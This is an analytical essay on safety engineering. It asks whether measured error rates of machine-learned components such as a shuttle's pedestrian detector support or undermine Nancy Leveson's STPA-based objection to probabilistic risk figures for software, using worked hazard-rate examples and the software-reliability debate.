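# Measured error rates of machine-learned controllers and the systems-theoretic objection to probabilities

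## Unsafe control actions, error rates and the quantities that connect them

Safety engineers often use probabilities. An engineer who knows how often a pump seizes and how often its backup fails to start can combine the two figures to estimate how often a plant will lose its cooling. There is an old dispute about whether this method also works for software, design flaws and human decisions. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and others who analyse safety as a control problem hold the no-probability position, which is that nobody should assign probabilities to hazards from those sources.

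Machine learning makes the dispute harder to ignore. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, and a learned controller is a learned component that chooses actions. Both are software, so the no-probability position ought to cover them. But their developers routinely measure how often they err and report the result as a rate. To decide whether this is the kind of number Leveson rejects, we need to define what makes an action unsafe and what an error rate is.

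### Safety as a control problem

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of hazard analysis, the analyst looks for unsafe control rather than failed components. The method was motivated by accidents in which every part met its requirements. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the Mars Polar Lander as an example in their handbook on the method. Sensors on the landing legs produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Such noise was normal for those sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

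An analysis starts from losses, meaning anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, injuries or a wrecked vehicle, and works back to hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The definition is deliberately limited to the system because its designers can't control the environment. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

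Next the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its stored description of the process and its surroundings, such as whether the aircraft is on the ground or whether the runway is empty. A control algorithm uses this model to choose the action. If the model is wrong, a controller that works exactly as designed can still issue a dangerous command.

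An unsafe control action is a control action that, in a particular context and worst-case environment, leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen. They describe the list as provably complete and illustrate it with an airliner's automatic brake. The table shows their example alongside a hypothetical one, a small driverless shuttle whose learned pedestrian detector feeds a brake controller.

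| How the action is unsafe | Aircraft autobrake (Leveson and Thomas) | Shuttle brake |
|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | No braking during the landing roll | No braking while a pedestrian crosses ahead |
| Present when it causes a hazard | Braking during a normal takeoff | Hard braking for nobody, with a bus close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Braking starts when there is no longer room to stop |
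| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft is down to taxi speed | Braking ends with the pedestrian still in the lane |

Every row has the same command but a different context, meaning the conditions in which the controller gives or withholds the command. The analyst can't tell whether braking is safe without knowing the context. Likelihood plays no part in this judgment. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, in which the analyst lists braking during takeoff as unsafe even if the pilots would probably notice and switch the system off, or if a backup exists.

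### Why hardware gets failure rates and software traditionally does not

The usual reason for treating software differently is a distinction in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the relevant clauses. A random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from physical degradation of the equipment. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation will remove it. Any failure that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic, so every software failure does too.

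The notes to these clauses explain why only hardware breakdowns are given a failure rate. Equipment contains many components, which degrade through many mechanisms at different speeds, so failures occur at unpredictable times but at a fairly predictable rate. A design error doesn't arise from this mixture of processes. If someone writes a wrong requirement, the software will fail whenever circumstances expose the mistake. Because those circumstances can't easily be predicted, the standard concludes that the failures can't be accurately quantified either.

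Schäbe, in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, which covers only hardware, observes that engineers have never described systematic failures with probabilistic models, because no one knows how. Instead, they rely on quality management, design principles, reviews and testing, which are meant to make systematic failures rare enough to ignore compared with random ones. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design flaws that matter. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, questions whether software and humans behave randomly at all.

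Schäbe also notes that a systematic failure still appears at a random time, because something in the environment has to trigger it. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* makes the same point about software. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, but the process that delivers the inputs may well be random, in which case the failures are random too.

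Learned detectors fit this description closely because, once training has fixed their parameters, the same image gives the same output. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a learned sign detector's behaviour as deterministic and systematic, but for calculation it assumes a constant probability that the detector will miss the sign in a randomly drawn image.

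Standards bodies have not agreed on how to classify such errors. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) keeps the two existing classes, systematic and random hardware failures, and adds measures against systematic failures on the ground that data defines a learned function's behaviour more than any specification does. ISO (2024), in a document on AI in road vehicles, lists "output insufficiencies" alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors, apparently as a third category. BSI, the British standards body, follows the road-vehicle scheme in a worked example about a traffic-sign detector. The example covers the learned component's own errors and leaves faults in the computer it runs on to a separate analysis.

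### Defining and estimating an error rate

The randomness in an error rate, then, lies in the inputs. Let $f$ be the component, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer, and $P$ the distribution from which pairs $(x, y)$ come. Score each output 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The error rate is the expected score, which statisticians call the expected 0-1 loss:

$$e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y] = P(f(x) \neq y)$$

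An error rate is a property of a component and an input distribution together, so it is undefined until someone specifies the distribution. The same detector has one error rate on photographs taken at noon and another on photographs taken at midnight.

Nobody knows $P$ in full, so testers estimate the error rate $e$ from a sample. They draw $n$ inputs independently from $P$, label them with the right answers, and count the errors, $k$. The estimate is $k/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a template for arguing that a vehicle's perception is safe enough, refines this estimate in two ways. It counts only dangerous errors, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres, because missing a distant one may do no harm. It also adds a margin for sampling error, 2.58 standard errors at 99% confidence. If the shuttle's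 detector misses 100 of 50,000 pedestrians in a night-time test, the estimate is 1 in 500, and the margin raises it to about 1 in 400.

The margin breaks down when the test finds no errors, which is the case where a safety engineer would most like to use it. The estimated error rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the calculated upper bound is also zero, however many pedestrians were in the sample.

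A clean test needs a different calculation. If the true error probability per demand is $e$, a demand being one occasion on which the system must respond correctly, then $n$ independent demands all pass without error with probability $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $e$ that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time. So set $(1-e)^n = 0.05$ and take logarithms: $n\ln(1-e) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $e$, $\ln(1-e)$ is very nearly $-e$, which leaves

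$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, and much of its literature is medical. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the simplest case, in which no harm in 100 patients is compatible with a risk of up to 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 cases. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) trace the rule to the exact one-sided binomial limit and warn against treating the 3 as the maximum number of future events.

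To support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000 by day, the shuttle's developers would need to test the detector on about 30,000 daytime pedestrians without a miss. A detector whose true miss rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass that test only one time in twenty, so a detector needs a true rate well below the claimed one to be likely to pass.

The rule works for hours as well as for demands. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) examines ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise from the specified function itself rather than from a malfunction. Its worked example sets the required test effort at $-\ln(1-\alpha)$ divided by the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour, where $\alpha$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence the numerator is again 3.0. Civil aerospace requires catastrophic failures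 to be rarer than one in a billion hours, and showing that by direct test would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years. Putze and colleagues reach the usual conclusion for automated driving, that engineers cannot feasibly drive enough miles and so have to break the rate of harm into factors and find evidence for each.

### From an error rate to a hazard rate

For the shuttle, a demand is a pedestrian crossing its path. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians by day and 1 in 500 by night, where a miss means that the detector does not report the person on first coming within braking range. The rate of hazardous events per hour is then

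$$H = D \times \left(\sum_{c} s_c\, e_c\, u_c \;+\; s_0\, e_0\, u_0\right)$$

$D$ is the number of demands per hour, which reflects how busy the route is. The sum runs over the contexts on the analysts' list, here day and night. For each context, $s_c$ is its share of the demands, $e_c$ is the probability that the detector errs there, and $u_c$ is the probability that an error becomes an unsafe control action. Often an error does not, because the detector may pick the person up a few frames later with room to spare, the person may step back, or the shuttle may already be braking for a stop. The term with the subscript 0 is the same product for contexts missing from the list. $D$ and the shares together make up the exposure, which is the number and mix of demands the deployed system meets.

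Suppose there are 20 crossings an hour, nine-tenths of them by day, and one miss in ten becomes an unsafe control action in either light. The unlisted contexts are set to zero for now. The average error probability is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029. That gives $H$ = 20 × 0.00029 × 0.1 = 0.00058 per hour, or one hazardous event in about 1,700 hours. Night accounts for a tenth of the crossings but more than two-thirds of $H$. If the operator extended the service until half the crossings fell after dark, $H$ would rise to 0.0021 per hour with no change to the detector.

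Suppose that one crossing in a thousand involves something missing from the list, such as a person hidden behind a large sheet of board, and that the detector misses half of these people. With the same one-in-ten chance, this term adds 0.001 per hour, more than the day and night terms combined.

The number of demands matters just as much. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, with separate scales for functions that act rarely and for those in frequent or continuous use. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* reproduces both scales. The strictest level on the per-demand scale requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 10,000, which the shuttle's 0.000029 per crossing would meet. This comparison is loose, since the standard's per-demand figure strictly concerns a function that is unavailable, not one that responds wrongly. The shuttle meets a pedestrian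 every three minutes, however, so the hourly scale is the relevant one. Its most lenient level requires a rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, and the shuttle's rate is 58 times that limit.

Published decompositions have much the same structure. Salay and colleagues multiply exposure to a dangerous scenario by the rate of misperception within it and by the rate at which misperceptions lead to a crash. They split the misperception rate by conditions such as weather and lighting, and add a residual term for crashes outside the listed scenarios. Putze and colleagues found that the example in ISO 21448 multiplies a single chain of factors, and replaced that product with a sum over all known combinations of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event.

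Both of those extend to harm. The shuttle formula stops at the unsafe control action and treats each one as a hazardous event, in keeping with STPA's worst-case reading. It is also narrower than an STPA analysis because it counts only hazards that begin with a missed pedestrian. Braking when no pedestrian is there would need a separate formula with different demands. The shuttle formula also would not cover an accident like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which no component erred.

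A test set mainly provides the error probabilities, $e_c$. It doesn't measure how many people cross the shuttle's path or how well the brakes work. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares the failure limits for safety integrity levels with the error rate of the best image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, which is about 1 in 100. The gap looks enormous, but the paper grants that many of these errors would not be catastrophic and that other subsystems could catch some of them, and benchmark scores don't account for either.

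Engineers disagree about how far to rely on such figures. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components in aircraft. Later that year, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposed listing every operating condition with its expected proportion, then computing the probability of failure over the whole list. Europe's aviation regulator regards such an estimate as necessary but not sufficient. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) writes that statistical methods could in theory be used on learned software, whose inner workings are hard to analyse, but that their use on safety-related software remains controversial.

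A measured error rate may supply the probability that, according to the no-probability position, cannot be assigned to software. If so, the position is mistaken, at least for learned components. Engineers who test software against its operational profile, the distribution of demands and contexts it meets in use, have long assumed that error rates can supply such a probability. Error rates may instead support the position, because they describe a component on a test distribution, while the hazard depends on the interactions and unlisted contexts that Leveson says nobody can quantify. A third possibility is that a rate is a probability of hazard only while stated conditions hold and somebody enforces them. One such condition might be that the shuttle keeps to the route, hours and weather of its test sample.

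## The case that learned components confirm the objection

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the core of safety engineering as finding every harm a system could cause, then assessing how severe and how probable each one is. Leveson accepts the search for harms and the grading of severity but objects to the use of probability, for reasons that come from ordinary hand-written software.

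### Leveson's reasons for rejecting the probabilities

Software does not wear out, and Leveson calls it "pure design" in the 2019 article *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*. A spare pump helps because two pumps seldom fail at the same time, but a second copy of a program has all the same flaws as the first. If the shuttle carried two computers running the same detector on the same images, both would miss the same pedestrians.

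In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) traces nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements, not coding errors. One case is the Mars Polar Lander. Another is an F-18 fighter lost after it entered an attitude that its engineers had assumed was impossible, so nobody had programmed the software to handle it. She also cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors found in testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous ones came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. If software causes accidents while doing what its requirements specify, counting its departures from those requirements will miss those accidents.

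Risk calculations also tend to assume that failures are independent. During the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation at once. If each had been out of service one day in twenty, independently of the others, all four would have been out together on one day in 160,000, or about once in 440 years. Leveson argues that they were not independent, because the same engineering and management decisions lay behind all four. Software makes the problem worse, since one program may read many sensors and command many devices. In the lecture slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson rejects the independence assumption for systems that are tightly coupled and full of software.

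A system also drifts even if nobody changes its design, because people come to use it differently and its surroundings change. Leveson adopts the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's idea that organisations under cost pressure migrate towards the edge of safe operation, so past records describe a safer system than the one now running. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized at Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed there from Dover with its doors open and arrived without incident. The *Herald* was on an unfamiliar route, in shallow water, at a port where crews had to flood the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow to the ramp.

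These arguments about causes seem largely right, but the evidence that probabilistic assessments fail in practice is weaker. Leveson's slides report that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing that it could not happen. But a collection of accidents leaves out the systems whose assessments gave a low probability of an accident and that never had one. If a thousand plants are each correctly assessed as having a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, we should still expect about one disaster, at a plant whose assessment gave it that low probability.

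The 2019 article compares official assessments with STPA studies on two defence projects. Official analysts rated the loss of displayed flight information on an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter as catastrophic but improbable, citing redundant hardware and rigorous software development. An STPA study then found realistic ways for this and other supposedly improbable failures to happen. In the second project, a naval vessel went into service on the basis of the official assessment and hit a nuclear submarine within two months, in circumstances resembling a scenario from the STPA study that the project had ignored. The comparisons show that the official analysts overlooked causes, but they cannot show how often those causes occur, and both come from people who developed or promote STPA.

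### Three claims within the objection

The no-probability position can mean that a hazard arising from a design flaw has no probability (the existence claim), that it has a probability nobody can estimate (the estimation claim), or that even a good estimate is the wrong guide for design (the usefulness claim). Leveson's texts switch between these claims, sometimes from one sentence to the next. A measured error rate bears on each claim differently.

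One accident in the 2011 book shows how closely the estimation and usefulness claims are related. An Air Force system had a relief valve and a backup, which the operator was to open if the first valve stayed shut. When the operator commanded the first valve to open, the indicator lights came on, but the valve had not moved. Its designers had wired the lights to detect power at the valve, not the valve's position. The operator therefore left the backup closed, and the system exploded. An extensive probabilistic assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. Leveson comments that the probability of the wiring error "was not quantifiable", which is the estimation claim. She adds that anyone who had identified the error should have removed it instead of giving it a probability, which is the usefulness claim.

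The estimation claim has the most support in the texts. According to the book, there is no accepted scientific way to get likelihoods for design errors or unsafe software behaviour, and engineers who have to produce one usually make it up. The 2019 article calls likelihood impossible to predict with any accuracy. Some of these statements are about early design, though. The book describes likelihood as "arguably, unknowable" before anyone has made any design decisions, and the article says estimates should improve as the design settles and test results come in.

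Leveson makes the usefulness claim most clearly in a remark about design flaws in general. If engineers knew enough to measure these flaws, Leveson writes, "it would be better to fix them than to try to measure them". This argument does not depend on whether the number exists or how accurate it is. Leveson also warns that a reassuring figure for component failures makes people stop looking for design errors.

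The existence claim is harder to find. The nearest sentence, again from the book, is that "statistical techniques that assume randomness are not applicable to software design flaws". Read strictly, this rules out only those techniques and leaves open whether a probability exists that another technique could find. Critics who attribute the existence claim to Leveson are inferring it, and Leveson's own substitute for probability counts against that inference.

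### Strength of controls as a substitute for likelihood

Leveson proposes keeping the risk matrix, a grid that combines a hazard's severity and likelihood, but judging likelihood by the strength of the available controls. The analyst uses STPA to find the causes of each unsafe control action, then asks what the design could do about each cause. The 2019 article suggests four grades. The table applies them to a hypothetical cause from the shuttle, a detector that does not recognise a person carrying a large sheet of board.

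| Grade | Strength of control (Leveson) | Hypothetical control on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design eliminates the cause, with high assurance | Fence the route so that nobody can cross it |
| 2 | Design makes the cause rarer or controls it | Add a laser scanner that reports any solid object |
| 3 | Design or operating procedures detect the cause and limit its effect | Fit a bumper that stops the shuttle on contact |
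| 4 | Only training and procedures are available | Tell staff not to carry boards across the route |

An earlier version helped NASA compare architectures for human space exploration. No relevant history existed, so domain experts rated how easily designers could mitigate each hazard. For an overheating nuclear reactor, leaving out nuclear power got a high rating because it removed the hazard, while a backup power supply got the lowest because it would only limit the damage. The team used weighted averages to combine these ratings with severity, and ranked hundreds of candidate architectures. Leveson concedes that reducing such considerations to a number is "clearly not ideal".

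The article accepts that analysts using the scheme can calculate how redundancy affects the likelihood of critical hardware failures they have identified. Two independent cameras that each break down on one trip in a thousand will both break down on one trip in a million. The article rejects the same multiplication for two copies of a program.

Leveson therefore does not treat likelihood as meaningless. The book's reason for the substitution is that hazards that are easier to mitigate are less likely to lead to accidents, and the article acknowledges an assumption that the controls will affect how likely the hazard is. Both statements assume that there is a likelihood for the grades to track. Leveson's main complaint is that engineers cannot measure this likelihood directly and do harm by pretending they can.

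The grades rank controls without indicating how far apart they are, so the shuttle's designers can't use them to determine whether a grade 2 control on a common cause does more good than a grade 1 control on a rare one. The article faults the ordinary risk matrix because nobody seems to have evaluated its accuracy scientifically, but it offers no such evaluation of the grades either. Anyone evaluating them would probably have to count accidents or near misses eventually.

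### What STPA analysts have written about machine learning

Leveson's slides state that probabilistic risk assessment "doesn't work for software or new technology or new designs". They also list extending STPA to machine learning as new research. They do not discuss measured error rates, so applying Leveson's arguments to such rates is an inference.

John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, has applied STPA to a learned controller. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the analysis, which preceded flight tests of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft. Neural networks trained by trial and error in simulation chose the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration. The analysts treated the networks as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around them would be enough.

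They found three gaps. Software limiters clipped each command to a permitted range, but did not block dangerous combinations of permitted commands. The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so the network could have rocked the aircraft in growing oscillations without exceeding a limit. A second safeguard switched the network off at fixed bounds of speed and altitude. Testers could not easily change these bounds, so they could test the safeguard only by flying the aircraft to them. The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the network was in control.

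The slides give no error rate for the network, and none of these findings depended on one. This fits the usefulness claim well but does not support the existence claim, because designers can plan for the worst case by assuming that a component could do anything, even when its error rate is known. Bowers and Thomas also use likelihood informally when they conclude that the aircraft's safeguards would not prevent "all likely concerns".

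Other users of the method make similar arguments. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that an AI system might be "operating exactly as it was trained" and still lead to hazards, which is Leveson's point about requirements applied to training. They also survey writers who think that neither probabilistic methods nor older ones based on component failure can deal with loss of control once a complex system includes AI. But the remedies proposed in that literature include new forms of probabilistic risk assessment as well as STPA, so it isn't uniformly opposed to probability. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues for analysing safety as a property of the whole system, including people and surroundings, instead of examining the learned model separately.

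Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, assume that the learned model is unreliable and look for safety in the controllers around it. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they listed 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50, including sending people onto trails in dangerous conditions. Some of the controllers they consider make a hazard less likely, and others make it less likely to cause a loss. They evidently see no conflict between STPA and talk of probability, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich seems to see none either. His *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) begins with traditional assessment of likelihood and severity, then moves to safety as control.

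### Extending the argument to learned components

None of these authors makes the full argument that measured error rates confirm Leveson's position, but its parts appear in their work and in the National Academies report.

The case begins with Leveson's definition of reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. If the labels in a test set are the requirements and the test distribution is the conditions, then a detector's reliability is one minus its error rate. Everything Leveson says about reliability then applies to error rates, including the conclusion that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A shuttle with a poor detector can be safe if it moves at walking pace along a fenced track, and a very good detector won't make a shuttle safe if the brakes are too weak for the hill.

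Improving the error rate can even make the shuttle more dangerous. Suppose a miss becomes an unsafe control action one time in twenty by day but one time in five at night, when headlights leave less room to recover. As before, nine-tenths of crossings are by day, and the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 20 in 10,000 at night. Engineers retrain it, and the figures become 1 in 50,000 by day and 26 in 10,000 at night. The overall error rate falls by about 4%, from 0.00029 to 0.000278. The rate of unsafe control actions per crossing rises by about 19%:

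$$0.9(0.0001)(0.05) + 0.1(0.002)(0.2) = 0.0000445$$

$$0.9(0.00002)(0.05) + 0.1(0.0026)(0.2) = 0.0000529$$

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real mechanism. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. This tradeoff does not account for which cases are dangerous unless the developers deliberately design it to.

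Engineers write a specification for each conventional component, but according to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. It is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two examples should get a response between their labels.

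If training data are the requirements, an omission from the data is a requirements flaw, the kind of flaw that Leveson blames for most software accidents. The Mars Polar Lander's requirements left out noise from the landing legs. A team collecting street images could similarly leave out people on mobility scooters. Data can also contain requirements that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A test set collected in the same way would contain the same snow, so the classifier would score well.

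A reviewer can read a written requirement and notice what is missing, but finding what is missing from a million images is much harder. In this respect, learned components look like a worse case of Leveson's problem.

The last part of the argument concerns the input distribution, without which an error rate is undefined. Leveson expects operators to change this distribution routinely because organisations adapt to cost and demand, for instance by extending the shuttle's timetable into the evening. On this view, the measured rate describes the controller under a set of conditions that the operator is already starting to change. How far error rates move when inputs change is an empirical question, but the argument depends only on the premise that a measured rate does not keep the distribution fixed.

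This last part may also rule out failure rates for hardware, because they depend on conditions too. Leveson's own definition of reliability includes the words "under given conditions". A pump that lasts ten years in clean water may last one in seawater, but nobody concludes that pumps have no failure rate. Any difference between pumps and learned components has to be one of degree. An engineer can describe a pump's conditions with a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and salinity, and check them with cheap instruments. No comparably short list describes the images that reach a camera on a busy street, so it is harder to apply an error rate measured in testing to deployment. That supports the estimation claim, but not the claim that the probability doesn't exist.

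### Whether a classifier's errors can be counted

The existence claim is weakest when the software is a classifier. Testers can show a detector 50,000 labelled pedestrians and count the misses. Choosing the images at random provides the randomness the statistics need, even if the detector is deterministic. Leveson's slides cite two evaluations in which the results of probabilistic risk assessments varied by three to four orders of magnitude. Measured error rates vary much less. If two teams each draw 50,000 pedestrians from the same distribution and each find about 100 misses, their estimates will usually agree to within about 30%.

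A defender of the objection could correctly reply that the flaw in the detector is always present, and that only encounters with images that trigger it have a frequency. But a hazard rate is a rate of encounters, so a defender who says this has accepted that the hazard can have a rate. The same reasoning applies to hand-written software. Learned classifiers differ mainly in practice, because their testers have large labelled samples and, often, enough errors to count.

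Testers, however, count disagreements with the labels. Suppose annotators for the shuttle's night-time test follow instructions to mark people who are standing or walking. The images contain 50,000 such people, and the detector misses 100 of them, or 1 in 500. The images also contain 250 people sitting or lying in the road, whom the annotators leave unmarked and the detector ignores. The detector therefore misses 350 of the 50,250 people in the images, or about 1 in 144. A test ten times as large would reduce the sampling error, but the measured miss rate would still be about 1 in 500. If the detector did report a person lying in the road, testers would count the detection as a false alarm.

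Leveson's requirements argument still applies even though the errors have been counted. The testers' number is an accurate estimate of a real probability, but the event it measures is not quite the one that matters. Better labels would fix this particular omission, but somebody would first have to notice it, which calls for a hazard analysis rather than a larger sample.

The National Academies propose to narrow the gap by dividing the operating conditions into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios and measuring the error rate within each one. Developers could then demand a much lower rate where errors do more harm, instead of letting common cases outweigh rare ones. This answers much of the complaint about averages, but the estimation problem remains. A system in an open environment will meet things that no scenario includes, so the National Academies also recommend that each learned component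 have a detector for novel inputs. Engineers can test such a detector only on novelties they already know about. They must assume that future novelties will resemble these, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

The usefulness claim has a different problem, because Leveson's advice to fix flaws instead of measuring them may not work for a learned component. An electrician can rewire a miswired indicator light, but a network that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 may have no single flaw to repair, and retraining it to catch one person can make it miss another. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system has to allow for its mistakes. Developers then need an error rate to choose an accuracy target, since they have to weigh the cost of more data against the cost of handling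 errors elsewhere.

An STPA analyst would answer that the flaw to fix is in the system, not the network. The XQ-58A's designers could add a check on combinations of commands without knowing how often the network would produce a bad one. But designing a safeguard also requires measuring the network when the safeguard can disrupt operation. If a safety monitor stops the shuttle whenever the detector is unsure, its designers need to know whether that will happen once a month or forty times a day, because an operator is likely to switch off a monitor that stops the shuttle forty times a day.

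## The case that measured error rates refute the objection

The test on 50,000 pedestrians rests on an argument older than machine learning. Software reliability researchers have long held that random inputs are enough to give a program with fixed flaws a failure probability, relative to its operational profile. If they are right, a learned component's error rate is an unusually well-measured failure probability.

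### Random inputs to a deterministic program

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, address computer scientists who think that statistics cannot be applied to deterministic software. If a program finishes on every input in some set, its code determines which of those inputs it handles correctly. If the inputs follow some probability distribution, called the operational profile, the program's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This is the error rate $e$ with the operational profile in place of $P$.

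Suppose a program reads a temperature sensor with 1,000 possible readings and gives the wrong output for two of them. The same program fails on 1 reading in 500 in a plant where all readings are equally common, but on only 1 in a million in a plant where those two readings together make up 1 in a million.

Ladkin and colleagues compare this with throwing a die. If a robot hand throws the die in a closed room, anyone who records its position, speed, spin and the air currents at release can calculate which face will land on top. The chance of a six is still one in six for people who know only that these quantities vary over a wide range. If the range is narrow, the chances change. A die that starts with the 1 on top, turns once a second and falls for one second will almost certainly land on 1. The probability is therefore a joint property of the die and the way it is thrown. Leveson is likewise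 right that a program taken alone has no failure rate, but nobody in the reliability tradition needs to assume that it does.

The argument also avoids Leveson's objection that techniques which assume randomness don't apply to design flaws, because it treats the inputs as random and the flaw as fixed.

Even if software has a failure probability, people can't always estimate it. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two leading figures in software reliability, argued in 1993 that nobody could confirm the extremely low failure rates required of some critical software before it had been used very extensively. They did not expect better statistics to remove the difficulty. They were confident that the probability exists, but partly agreed with the objection about estimating it.

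### The counter and the leap day

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, attack the way reliability researchers make such estimates. Many of these researchers treat the running of software as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of success, like repeated tosses of one coin. Daniels and Tudor accept that an output is either right or wrong, but argue that the probability of success usually changes from one run to the next.

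One of their examples is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter every time it runs. The counter can't hold a number above 65,535, so on run 65,536 it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong output. After 65,535 runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure probability below about 1 in 22,000 with 95% confidence, even though the next run is certain to fail. That record also exceeds the 46,000 failure-free demands that an annex to IEC 61508 lists for safety integrity level 3 at 99% confidence.

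Their other main example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that both examples break the conditions for using the model. An analyst must first define a trial, with a known starting state, an input that starts it and two definite outcomes. The relevant probability is that a trial succeeds, not that the software succeeds on an arbitrary run. Each trial must also have the same chance of success whatever happened in earlier trials.

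Ladkin illustrates these conditions with a simplified version of the device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. UK regulators require operators to evaluate such devices statistically. Each trial starts with all memory at zero. An input line then stays high for a set time, and the device either issues the shutdown command or fails to. After a command it resets completely, so one trial can't influence the next.

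The counter program fails the independence condition because each run leaves the counter higher for the next one. Ladkin points out that programmers commonly reset memory before a calculation to prevent this. He is correct, but resetting only helps if the program also resets in use. If testers reset the counter before every trial and operators then left the program running for months, the operators would reach the 65,536th run, which the tests would never have covered.

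Ladkin replies to the leap-day example that the date is an input to the program. Every date in future use will be later than every date in the test, so the test profile and the future profile have no dates in common. Nobody was therefore entitled to the high confidence that Daniels and Tudor describe. Ladkin adds that a record measured in hours calls for a model of failures in continuous time, such as a Poisson process, instead of a series of trials.

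Neither example shows that software lacks a failure probability. If the counter program keeps running after its wrong output, it fails once in every 65,536 runs. The calendar program fails on one day in 1,461. These frequencies are definite, but they are hard to estimate from an unrepresentative period of operation. A tester would have to realise that the date mattered, then set the clock to about 4,400 dates chosen at random from the four-year cycle to have a 95% chance of hitting the leap day.

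Ladkin's reply accepts that these models don't usually support any confidence about what software will do with "a hitherto unseen input". This concession covers only inputs that had no chance of entering the test sample. Taken literally, it would also rule out error rates for image classifiers, since almost every image that reaches a camera is new, but a random sample does support conclusions about new inputs from the distribution that the tester sampled. A pedestrian who crosses the shuttle's path tomorrow is new, but the test could have included people like that pedestrian. A sample of dates between March 2016 and 28 February 2020, however, could not have included a leap day.

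Ladkin also grants that a reliability estimate will mislead if the program depends on inputs that its designers haven't recognised. The example is a North Sea trial in which experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals near a ship and its radar stopped working. The radar's manufacturer told them that it didn't use satellite navigation, but one small component took its timing from those signals. Ladkin wants developers to know exactly what goes into their system. That is sound advice, but it requires somebody to complete an analysis of the design before anyone can trust the statistics, and Leveson argues that accidents come from what such analyses miss.

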